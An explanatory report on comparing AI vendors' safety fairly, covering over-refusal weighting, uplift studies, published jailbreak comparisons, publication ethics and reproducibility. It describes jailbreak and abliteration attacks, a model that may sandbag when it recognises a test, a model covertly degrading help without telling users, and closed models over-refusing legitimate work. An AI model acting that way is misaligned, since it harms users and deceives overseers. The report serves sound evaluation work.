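When a filter passes some requests to another model, evaluators have to decide how to score the substitute's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators handled this with Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in the score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every passed-on request as a failure. Publishing both is better, because readers may want to know about either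 the service or the model.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), an attack's success against GPT-5-mini changed with the reasoning-effort setting, and more effort didn't reliably make the model safer. Vendors also define their settings differently, so "high" effort may mean far more reasoning on one API than on another.

The charity can check whether a vendor has trained its model on the public requests by reporting scores on public and unpublished requests separately. If vendor A's model beats vendor B's only on the public ones, a likely explanation is that vendor A trained on them, provided the two sets are about equally hard for the other vendors' models.

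Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model may refuse more or hide its abilities when it recognises a test. This effect may be stronger in one vendor's model than in another's.

### Counting over-refusal and severity

The safest-looking product may simply refuse a lot. Suppose the charity sends each request once and gets these results from two vendors:

| Result | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
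| Harmful replies to 400 harmful requests | 20 (5%) | 32 (8%) |
| Refusals of 200 harmless look-alikes | 60 (30%) | 6 (3%) |
| Harmful replies with complete, usable instructions | 15 | 4 |
| Harmful replies with only vague or partial help | 5 | 28 |

Vendor A wins on attack success rate. To count over-refusal as well, the charity could choose a weight *w* and add *w* times the over-refusal rate to the rate of harmful replies. Vendor A's total would be 5 + 30*w* and vendor B's would be 8 + 3*w*, and the lower total is better. The totals are equal when *w* is 1/9, so vendor B wins if the charity weights over-refusal more than a ninth as heavily as harmful replies.

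Weighting replies by severity can also reverse the ranking. If a reply with complete instructions counts as 1 and a vague one as *v*, vendor A scores 15 + 5*v* and vendor B scores 4 + 28*v*. Vendor B has the lower score, and so looks safer, whenever *v* is less than about half.

No statistical method can choose these weights. A pharmacist loses a lot when a chatbot won't discuss forged prescriptions, while a parent may not mind the refusals. The charity should fix its definition of severity before the test. Because a single total would hide the choice of weights, it should also publish the separate results and the weights at which the ranking changes.

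*RefusalBench*, for example, has 141 questions in sets of three. Each set poses the same kind of task about a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Weidener and colleagues subtracted the refusal rate on the harmless questions from the rate on the riskiest ones, a measure known as Youden's J. A model that refused everything would score 0, and one that refused all of the riskiest questions but none of the harmless ones would score 1.

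| Model | Refused, riskiest questions | Refused, harmless questions | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models but hardly distinguished between safe and risky questions. Grok 4.20 came seventh on refusals but distinguished between them best. However, even the riskiest questions described legitimate research, so refusing them wasn't always right. When Weidener and colleagues replaced them with 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for distinguishing safe from risky requests rose from 0.13 to 0.92. Testers have to decide which requests a model should refuse before they can interpret this kind of score.

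Refusal rates also don't distinguish partial answers from full compliance. On the riskiest questions, Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0%, but grading the replies showed that each fully complied with 16.2%. Gemini gave partial answers to most of the rest.

A tester can't estimate over-refusal from the rate of harmful replies, because studies disagree about how the two are related. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. The studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) found no model that did best on both measures. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more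 reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### When a harmful answer gives an attacker real help

A harmful answer may be wrong, or no more useful than the first page of web search results. Even accurate instructions may not help somebody who lacks the skill or materials to follow them. An attack success rate counts all these answers as successes.

The uplift ratio measures how much an AI system helps people by comparing those who have it with those who have only ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the system alone, to show whether people add anything to what it can do. If nobody succeeds with ordinary tools but some people succeed with AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the system has given people an entirely new ability.

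Two products can rank in opposite orders on uplift and attack success. Suppose product A gives harmful replies to 10% of requests and product B to 3%. In a safe stand-in task, 20% of volunteers succeed with web search, 22% with product A and 60% with product B. Dividing each product's success rate by the web search rate gives an uplift ratio of 1.1 for A and 3.0 for B. B provides more uplift because volunteers who persist get accurate help and can ask follow-up questions, while A's answers are poor.

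These experiments are slow and expensive, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough volunteers for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track whether their models help people cause serious harm, but they use different tasks and criteria. Readers therefore can't tell from the published uplift results which company's model is more dangerous.

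Uplift is the wrong measure when the reply itself does the harm. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to starve themselves, it makes no difference whether the teenager could have found similar encouragement on a website.

### Products as shipped or models under equal conditions

Using the same procedure on every product doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a Canadian system that works in English and French. A fair test of that system needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts for each language. Similarly, whether a tester should equalise the vendors' settings depends on the question the tester is trying to answer.

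| Choice | Comparing products as shipped | Comparing models under equal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which product is more likely to give its users forbidden help? | Which model resists better when everything around it is the same? |
| Who needs the answer | Customers, parents and regulators | Researchers, and developers choosing a model to build on |
| System prompt | Each vendor's own | The same text for every model |
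| Temperature and reasoning | Each vendor's defaults | The same temperature and a similar amount of reasoning |
| Filters | On | Off, or the same filter for every model |
| Answers from a substitute model | Included | Excluded, with the number reported |

Both comparisons need the same definition of harm, equal budgets and a judge that the tester has checked on every vendor.

A comparison of models should leave out each vendor's own safety instructions. The charity should also be careful about excluding answers from a substitute model, because the requests that trigger a substitution are probably among the most dangerous. If it excludes a request for one vendor, it should exclude the same request for all four.

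Outsiders can rarely test commercial models under fully equal conditions, because they can't switch off the vendors' filters. They can do so with open-weight models run on their own computers. System prompts also affect some models much more than others. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative prompts on five models, the refusal rates of Anthropic's two models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. The providers' ranking stayed the same, but a comparison that uses one shared prompt should still check at least one other.

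The charity's design compares the services that developers buy through the API. To find out which chatbot is safest for teenagers, the charity would have to test the consumer apps, with people copying the messages in by hand, as research assistants did for Kirgis and colleagues.

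## How can a comparison of vendors be published without reading as an attack on one of them?

A published comparison can name the worst product and still be fair, but the tester has to choose the models and measures in advance, give every vendor the same chance to reply, and base the headline on the main result. The tester also has to disclose who paid for the test and what the tester sells. In several well-known comparisons, the numbers were defensible, but the wording or the headline made one company look uniquely bad.

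### Three in five models fail a terrorism test

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a comparison of AI models on 9 October 2026. The test used 627 requests that somebody planning an attack might make. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, the group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100. The score measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on the most severe subjects. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice and two provisionally passed. The "three in five" figure comes from those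 81 models, which are 60% of the 134.

One complete answer is enough to fail a model, so the pass mark gets stricter as the test gets longer. A model that completely answers one mass-casualty request in a thousand has about a 5% chance of failing a test with 50 such requests, but a 47% chance with 627. A strict mark makes sense for this subject, but it means that "failed" can describe both a model that completely answered one request and a model that answered nearly all of them.

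The test also included 13 copies of open-weight models altered by "abliteration", which finds and cancels the pattern in a model's weights that leads to refusals. All 13 failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 after it. If the 134 ranked models include these 13, then 68 of the other 121 (56%) also failed, so the altered copies explain little of the headline figure.

Some news outlets changed the result. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, citing CBS, reported that the safeguards had been removed from the models and that three out of five then failed. A reader would conclude that two in five altered models had passed, when none had. CBS had reported the three-in-five result and the result for altered models separately, a few lines apart, and TRT Haber probably merged them. TechCentral.ie's *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* rounded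 60% up in its headline. LBC based its headline on a single altered model that a self-described Nazi was selling as a chatbot. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), a news agency story, reported the result correctly.

Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies it named on 8 October, one day before publication. Meta replied that it had tested Llama 3.1 for safety and that its policy forbids harmful uses. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the altered models, welcomed the benchmark but said some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research. He also objected to treating "abliterated" as a synonym for "harmful". Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because advanced closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and refused to help.

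### Cisco's test of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 to enormous publicity. Less than two weeks later, Cisco and University of Pennsylvania researchers published a security test of it. They ran an automated jailbreak search on 50 requests picked at random from HarmBench, and R1 gave a harmful reply to every one. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the five other models in the comparison.

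| Model | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. R1 and Llama differed on only two requests, both in Llama's favor. If the two models were equally weak, both requests would favor the same model half the time by chance, so the test gives no good reason to rank Llama above R1.

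Cisco called the results "alarming" and wrote that R1's score "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown "at least partial resistance". For Llama 3.1 405B, that partial resistance meant blocking only 4% of the attacks. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test couldn't show this, because it compared finished models that differed in many other ways. Llama is evidence against the idea, since Meta trained it at great expense and it did almost as badly as R1.

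The post recommends third-party guardrails and mentions AI Defense, a Cisco product that uses a similar testing method. It doesn't include a reply from DeepSeek or say whether Cisco asked for one.

Most of the coverage was about DeepSeek alone. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had "failed every single test". CX Today's headline said that Cisco's researchers "shred" DeepSeek, although the article reported that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Futurism's headline also mentioned only DeepSeek, although its article included Llama's 96%. One commenter under Cisco's post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better", and another asked how confident Cisco was in its claim about training.

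### The US government's comparison with DeepSeek

At the end of September 2025, CAISI, the American government institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In one test with a common jailbreak, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

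CAISI presented its results in a much more partisan way than Cisco did. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that CAISI's document described Chinese models as "adversary AI". *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on Chinese models "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of the secretary's department, and the government wants American companies to win.

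Some of the measures could hardly have made an American company look bad. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. An even-handed test of propaganda would include Washington's false claims as well as Beijing's. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also lists lower adoption as one of DeepSeek's weaknesses, but warns that DeepSeek is driving a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models.

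Eric Hartford, who develops the Dolphin models, accused the agency of demonising DeepSeek. He argued that it had found no hidden spyware or backdoor and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a national threat. Hartford has an interest in the dispute because his own models are designed not to refuse. His complaint about tone is fair, but it doesn't account for the gap between 94% and 8%.

### Two rivals test each other

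OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models in August 2025. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the tests, so the results didn't describe the products on sale.

Each company reported something unflattering about itself. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own Claude models in many of its tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse more readily. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. A hostile writer could have reduced OpenAI's finding to "Claude refuses to answer" or "OpenAI's models make things up".

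OpenAI warned that neither company was aiming for an exact comparison, because each knew its own models far better and had different access to the other's. Both companies gave their reports neutral titles that described the exercise as a pilot.

Mutual testing discourages exaggeration, but it could also encourage two companies to go easy on each other, and readers can't tell whether they did. Neither incentive applies to a charity with no product to sell.

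### Hiding which product did what

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, kept each company's results anonymous after covertly testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, names all four products but calls them Platforms A to D in the results. Investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help with an attack.

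GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between platforms. Naming the platforms would have encouraged readers to rank them anyway.

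Anonymity was therefore a sensible choice for GAO, but it allows each company to let its customers assume that the most alarming answers came from another vendor. If a tester has run the same test on every product, as the charity plans to do, withholding the names protects the vendors without helping anyone who has to choose between them.

### What antivirus testing learned

Companies that test antivirus software have argued about fairness for much longer. In February 2017 NSS Labs, an American testing company, was about to publish a comparison that included Falcon, a product from the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike sued to stop publication, saying that the test was incomplete and that NSS had obtained the software in breach of its terms. A federal judge refused to block publication, and NSS released the results with a "caution" rating for Falcon.

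Two years later the companies settled. NSS withdrew the result and said it was inaccurate because the testers hadn't properly configured Falcon with its prevention features turned on. A vendor that calls a test unfair may be right, or it may be trying to suppress a bad result. If NSS had resolved the question of settings before publication, it could have avoided the error and the retraction.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted a testing standard in 2018. Testers who follow it publish a test plan and notify the vendors whose products they will test. Those vendors can comment on the plan and the results, but they can't veto the test.

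NSS sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike and two other vendors that year, alleging that they had conspired to shut out testers who didn't follow the standard. NSS later dropped the case, so no court ruled on the allegation. The worry is still reasonable, because vendors who help write the rules for fair testing can make independent testing slow and expensive.

AMTSO's rule on advance notice also needs changing for red-teaming. A vendor that knows when the charity's test will start could tighten its filters for a week or watch the charity's account. GAO avoided this by testing covertly. The charity can also test covertly if it deposits a dated copy of its plan with a university or a lawyer before testing starts, then shows the plan to all four vendors after collecting the data.

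### Settling the models and measures first

The plan should name the models, the main measure, the pass mark if there is one, and the rule for leaving a model out. Cisco did part of this well by drawing its 50 requests at random, which prevented it from picking the ones R1 handled worst. But Cisco plainly ran the test because R1 was famous, and it included five competitors mainly for comparison.

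Readers should also be able to see what happened to every model tested. Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models but ranked only 134, leaving out 28. There may be an innocent reason, such as broken connections, but a tester who can drop models after seeing the results can change a headline percentage. The charity should list each excluded model and the reason for excluding it.

The comparison should use only measures that any vendor in the test could fail. CAISI's jailbreak test meets this condition, but its count of Communist Party narratives doesn't.

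### Declaring money and other interests

A tester that sells no AI safety product can still have competing interests, and Tech Against Terrorism is an example. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the pilot version of its benchmark as self-funded, but the organisation has had support from several governments and from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, according to its *Transparency Report*. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded that forum, so the companies behind it include makers of AI models. Tech Against Terrorism's founder, Adam Hadley, also runs an AI consultancy, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The October report recommends that governments and developers fund independent benchmarks, which could include Tech Against Terrorism's own.

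None of this suggests that anyone distorted the results. Some of these interests would favour harsh findings and others lenient ones. Readers can weigh them only if the report lists them together near the top, instead of leaving them in a profile of the founder and an old transparency document.

Cisco didn't hide its commercial interest, but presented it as advice. A plain statement would have served readers better, such as "Cisco sells a product that protects AI applications against attacks like these." CAISI could have said that it is part of a department that promotes American industry. The charity should list its donors, any free credits it received, and any staff who have worked for, or hold shares in, any of the four vendors.

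### Giving every vendor the same right of reply

GAO set the best example by printing statements from all four companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* shows that these statements added a lot. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no baseline without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift. SpaceXAI said that it moderates accounts differently and that GAO's paid American accounts counted as lower-risk than free or foreign ones. If so, a tester with a free account might have met stricter safeguards, which anyone repeating the work would want to know.

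OpenAI asked where some of the details in the plans had come from. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more. GAO kept its finding that ChatGPT had ultimately provided usable information.

That was the right way to handle a vendor's own rerun. If the charity replaced one vendor's score with a better one from a newer model, it would have to retest the other three as well. It can instead print the vendor's claim beside the original result and say who ran the test.

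Corrections also have to apply equally to every vendor. If vendor A proves that the charity's script scored some replies wrongly, the charity should rescore all four products, even if the other vendors never noticed the error.

Tech Against Terrorism gave companies one day to respond, in which they could write a press statement but hardly check an answer to one of 627 requests. The charity should send every vendor its own results, the exact sentences that mention it and the proposed headline, and set the same deadline and word limit for all replies. It should print the replies in full and record any vendor that didn't answer. The vendor of the top-ranked product should get the same offer, because that product's score may also be wrong.

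### Reporting strengths, uncertainty and near-ties

The strongest results in Tech Against Terrorism's test got much less attention than the failures. The models mostly refused users who claimed to be terrorists with harmful intent, giving a usable response in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Developers can see from this gap what to fix. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 and Falcon3-7B scored 99, though neither was one of the two models that passed.

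The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, named both the highest and lowest scorers in a 2025 test of 17 open models. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 came first with 84 out of 100 and Google's Gemma-3 came last with 57. Naming the winner shows that a safer product is possible, so the vendor in last place can't easily say that nobody could do better. Publishers still need to report the three measures behind the score separately.

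Products whose scores the test can't separate should share a rank. In Cisco's table, R1 and Llama would share the bottom rank, and o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would share the top. The test can't clearly separate GPT-4o from Llama, but seven attacks that worked on R1 failed on GPT-4o, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time if the two were equally weak. With six models in the table, one such result is only suggestive. The tester can say that at least 43 of the 50 attacks worked on each of R1, Llama and GPT-4o.

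### Writing the headline from the main result

Suppose the charity's four products give harmful replies to 16, 20, 24 and 80 of the 400 requests. Three products failed on about 5% of requests and one failed on 20%. That gap is the main result, so it is fair to name the fourth product in a headline. If the fourth product had failed on 28 requests instead of 80, all four failure rates would be between 4% and 7%, and a headline about the "worst" one would present random variation as a finding.

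"Three in five models failed" passes this test because it summarises all the models without singling anyone out, but it leaves out the 51 that neither passed nor failed. The National led instead with the finding that all but two of the 134 models gave useful information, which is also accurate but treats partial help the same as complete answers. "81 of 134 models failed and two passed" would have been clearer than either, and harder to mistranslate. A separate sentence could have said that all 13 altered copies failed.

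Cisco's summary shows what a rewrite can do. Cisco introduced its main finding with the words "The results were alarming: DeepSeek R1 exhibited a 100% attack success rate". The charity might have written:

> Our automated attack succeeded on all 50 test requests with DeepSeek R1, 48 with Llama 3.1 405B and 43 with GPT-4o. The test was too small to show a difference between R1 and Llama. The attack succeeded least often with OpenAI's o1-preview, on 13 requests. Cisco sells protection against such attacks.

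The rewrite keeps the finding that R1 failed every time. It drops "alarming", a judgment readers can make themselves, and adds the comparison they need to make it. These changes make Meta and OpenAI look worse without making DeepSeek look better.

### The case for naming vendors bluntly

Some campaigners would say that this care helps the companies. A teenager who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot doesn't have the vendor's lawyers or press office. Long lists of caveats give journalists a reason to drop the story, and a company can use a two-week reply period to prepare its excuses. Tech Against Terrorism argues that "informed buyers move companies faster than rules do", and buyers can't act on a result that identifies the vendor only as "Platform C".

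The history of NSS Labs partly supports this view. Few small testers could afford a lawsuit like CrowdStrike's, so a tester may soften an accurate finding to avoid one. Grouping results into broad bands can also hide serious failures. If CAISI had politely placed a model that complied with 94% of malicious requests in a band called "needs improvement", it would have misled people.

But these are arguments for clear names and numbers, which a fair report can give in its first sentence. They don't justify calling a near-tie a stark contrast. Exaggeration also lets the vendor attack the adjective and ignore the result. Where one product is clearly worse, the charity should say so plainly.

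### Do companies change after publication?

The best evidence that naming vendors leads them to improve their products comes from tests of software that analyses faces. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. All three did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

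Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too. Still, by publishing error rates without insults, the original study persuaded the companies it named to fix the weakness quickly.

The evidence on chatbots is weaker because it is mostly companies' own statements. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Killer Apps*, a test of whether chatbots would help teenagers plan violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of ten did, and that Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven test cases. Meta and Microsoft later said they had made fixes, according to Gizmodo. Google and OpenAI said they already had new models in place, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. All four companies in GAO's test also said their products had improved since, although GAO hadn't published which product gave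 which answer. Anonymous results may therefore also put some pressure on companies, or the companies may have been improving their products anyway.

After researchers extracted R1's hidden system prompt in early 2025 and notified DeepSeek, the company fixed the flaw. Its models' resistance to jailbreaks seems to have changed much less. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked without modification. Bad publicity didn't drive users away, as downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report that autumn.

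## What does another team need in order to reproduce the result?

Another team needs the exact requests and settings, the saved replies, the judge's instructions, and a system that still behaves as it did during the original test. The charity can supply everything except the system. Vendors change filters and retire models, so the charity should plan for a time when nobody can repeat its test.

### Three ways to check a result

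Reanalysis means rerunning the scoring and statistics on the original team's saved replies. Reproduction means sending the same requests to the same model snapshot with the same settings and getting a consistent result. Confirmation means testing the conclusion with new requests or newer models.

| | Reanalysis | Reproduction | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the new team needs | Saved replies, judge and code | Requests, attack, settings and the same snapshot | A precise statement of the claim and the method |
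| What agreement shows | The published figures follow from the replies | The system behaves the same way for somebody else | The conclusion holds beyond the original requests |
| After the vendor changes a filter | Still possible | Tests a different system | Possible, but disagreement is hard to interpret |
| After the vendor retires the model | Still possible | Impossible, unless the weights are public | Possible only on other models |

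Model retirement affects vendors unequally. Anyone with enough computing power can still test DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, the two worst performers in Cisco's comparison, because their weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn the two best performers, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so nobody outside those companies can check whether the models deserved their better scores.

Saved replies are therefore the most durable record a tester can leave. A dispute from 2023 shows their value. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers concluded that the model had got worse.

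Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton found from the published replies that the June version of GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code. The scoring script treated the marks as part of the program, so good code failed. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. The original study had also tested whether the model could identify primes using only prime numbers, so a change in which answer the model favoured could look like a loss of ability. With other numbers added, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but part of the measured decline came from the scoring.

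Reproduction alone wouldn't have revealed the problem with the code, because a team using the same script would have got the same 10%. Similarly, a red team that copied the keyword matching Nguyen and colleagues tried on translation attacks would have reproduced a result made up mostly of useless replies.

Repeating a test can also reveal that the attacks being compared had unequal budgets, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they reran the Llama 2 attack. But these repeats each cover only a few attacks, so they don't show what share of published red-team results could be reproduced.

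### How close should a repeat come?

Suppose 20% of one vendor's 2,000 replies to the story template were harmful. A new team sends the same 400 requests, again five times each, and finds that 17% of the replies are harmful. Whether this counts as a failure to reproduce the result depends on how much the figure should vary by chance.

If the system hasn't changed, the only chance variation comes from the replies, because the requests are the same. With *n* requests, *m* replies to each, a harmful share *p*, and a correlation ρ between replies to the same request, 95% of repeats should agree with the original to within about:

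1.96 × √(2(1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nm*))

With ρ at 0.5, as in the earlier cost example, that is 1.8 percentage points. A gap of 3 points therefore suggests a cause other than chance, such as a difference in the filters, the judge or the script.

If the new team writes 400 requests of its own, chance also affects which requests it writes. The allowance for chance then becomes 4.3 points, so a gap of 3 points would not be surprising.

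Checking whether the new figure falls inside the original team's 95% confidence interval is too strict when the test uses new requests, because both figures contain chance error. Even a perfect repeat would land outside the interval about one time in six.

Two teams can also get the same total but different results on individual requests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, points out that two agents with the same accuracy may behave very differently if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. The new team should therefore compare results request by request, which it can do only if the charity publishes the result for each request under a code number.

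### Why identical calls give different answers

Most of the variation between replies comes from sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In practice, replies still vary at temperature zero, even though the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same reply every time.

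*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the American AI developer Thinking Machines, explains why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The company's researchers sent an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

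Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server processes requests from several customers together, in a batch. When the server is busy, the batch is larger, and the software may add up the same numbers in a different order. This slightly changes the rounding, and so the probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the change can alter which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. The charity's reply can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

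Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the fix made the server slower. A speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so it helps a team that tests open-weight models on its own machines but not a customer of a commercial API.

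*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect a model's output. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

For the charity, this is mostly another source of random variation, which repeated samples already allow for. A new team should expect to match the failure rate but not the model's exact wording.

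### Changes that nobody announces

A change to the system is a more serious problem, because extra samples don't average it out. Vendors can adjust a filter at any time without renaming the model.

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5. According to the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Fable 5 would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer and AI blogger, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers objected, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards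 visible.

The 0.03% figure offers testers little reassurance. An organisation that studies how well models do AI research could have been among the few affected, and many of its requests might have triggered the restriction. Its records would have contained poor replies that looked ordinary, with no refusal or error code. A team at another organisation asking about something else would have seen nothing unusual.

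The charity can look for unannounced changes with a method called model equality testing, which compares two sets of replies to the same prompts. It first needs a measure of similarity, such as the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. Then it calculates:

difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

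If both sets came from the same system, replies from different sets should be about as similar as replies from the same set, and the difference should be close to zero. To find out how far from zero it could fall by chance, a program shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the system has probably changed.

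This is cheap, because the prompts can be harmless and the replies short. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 25 prompts and replies of at most 50 tokens. The charity could collect and save such replies on the first and last day of its test. A new team could then collect its own replies and compare them with the saved ones before paying for the full run.

Cai and colleagues found that the method usually missed small changes to smaller models, and that honest hosts running the same model with different software could look different. A positive result also doesn't show whether the model's refusals have changed, and a filter that acts only on dangerous requests would leave the harmless replies untouched.

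### Hosts that serve altered models

Many companies rent out access to the same open-weight model, but they don't all run it the same way. A host can save money by quantizing the model, or storing its weights with fewer digits. It might also substitute a smaller model without saying so. Two teams that both report testing "Llama 3.1 70B" may therefore have tested different things.

Cai and colleagues tried several ways for a customer to catch this:

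- **Classifying the text.** Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish a model from its own quantized version, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.
- **Asking the model what it is.** Models often know their family name but not their size or precision, and a host can tell a model to give a false name.
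- **Comparing replies at temperature zero.** Over 100 prompts, the replies from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, so a mismatch proves nothing.
- **Comparing probabilities.** The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens are much more revealing than its text. But the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and some APIs don't provide the probabilities.

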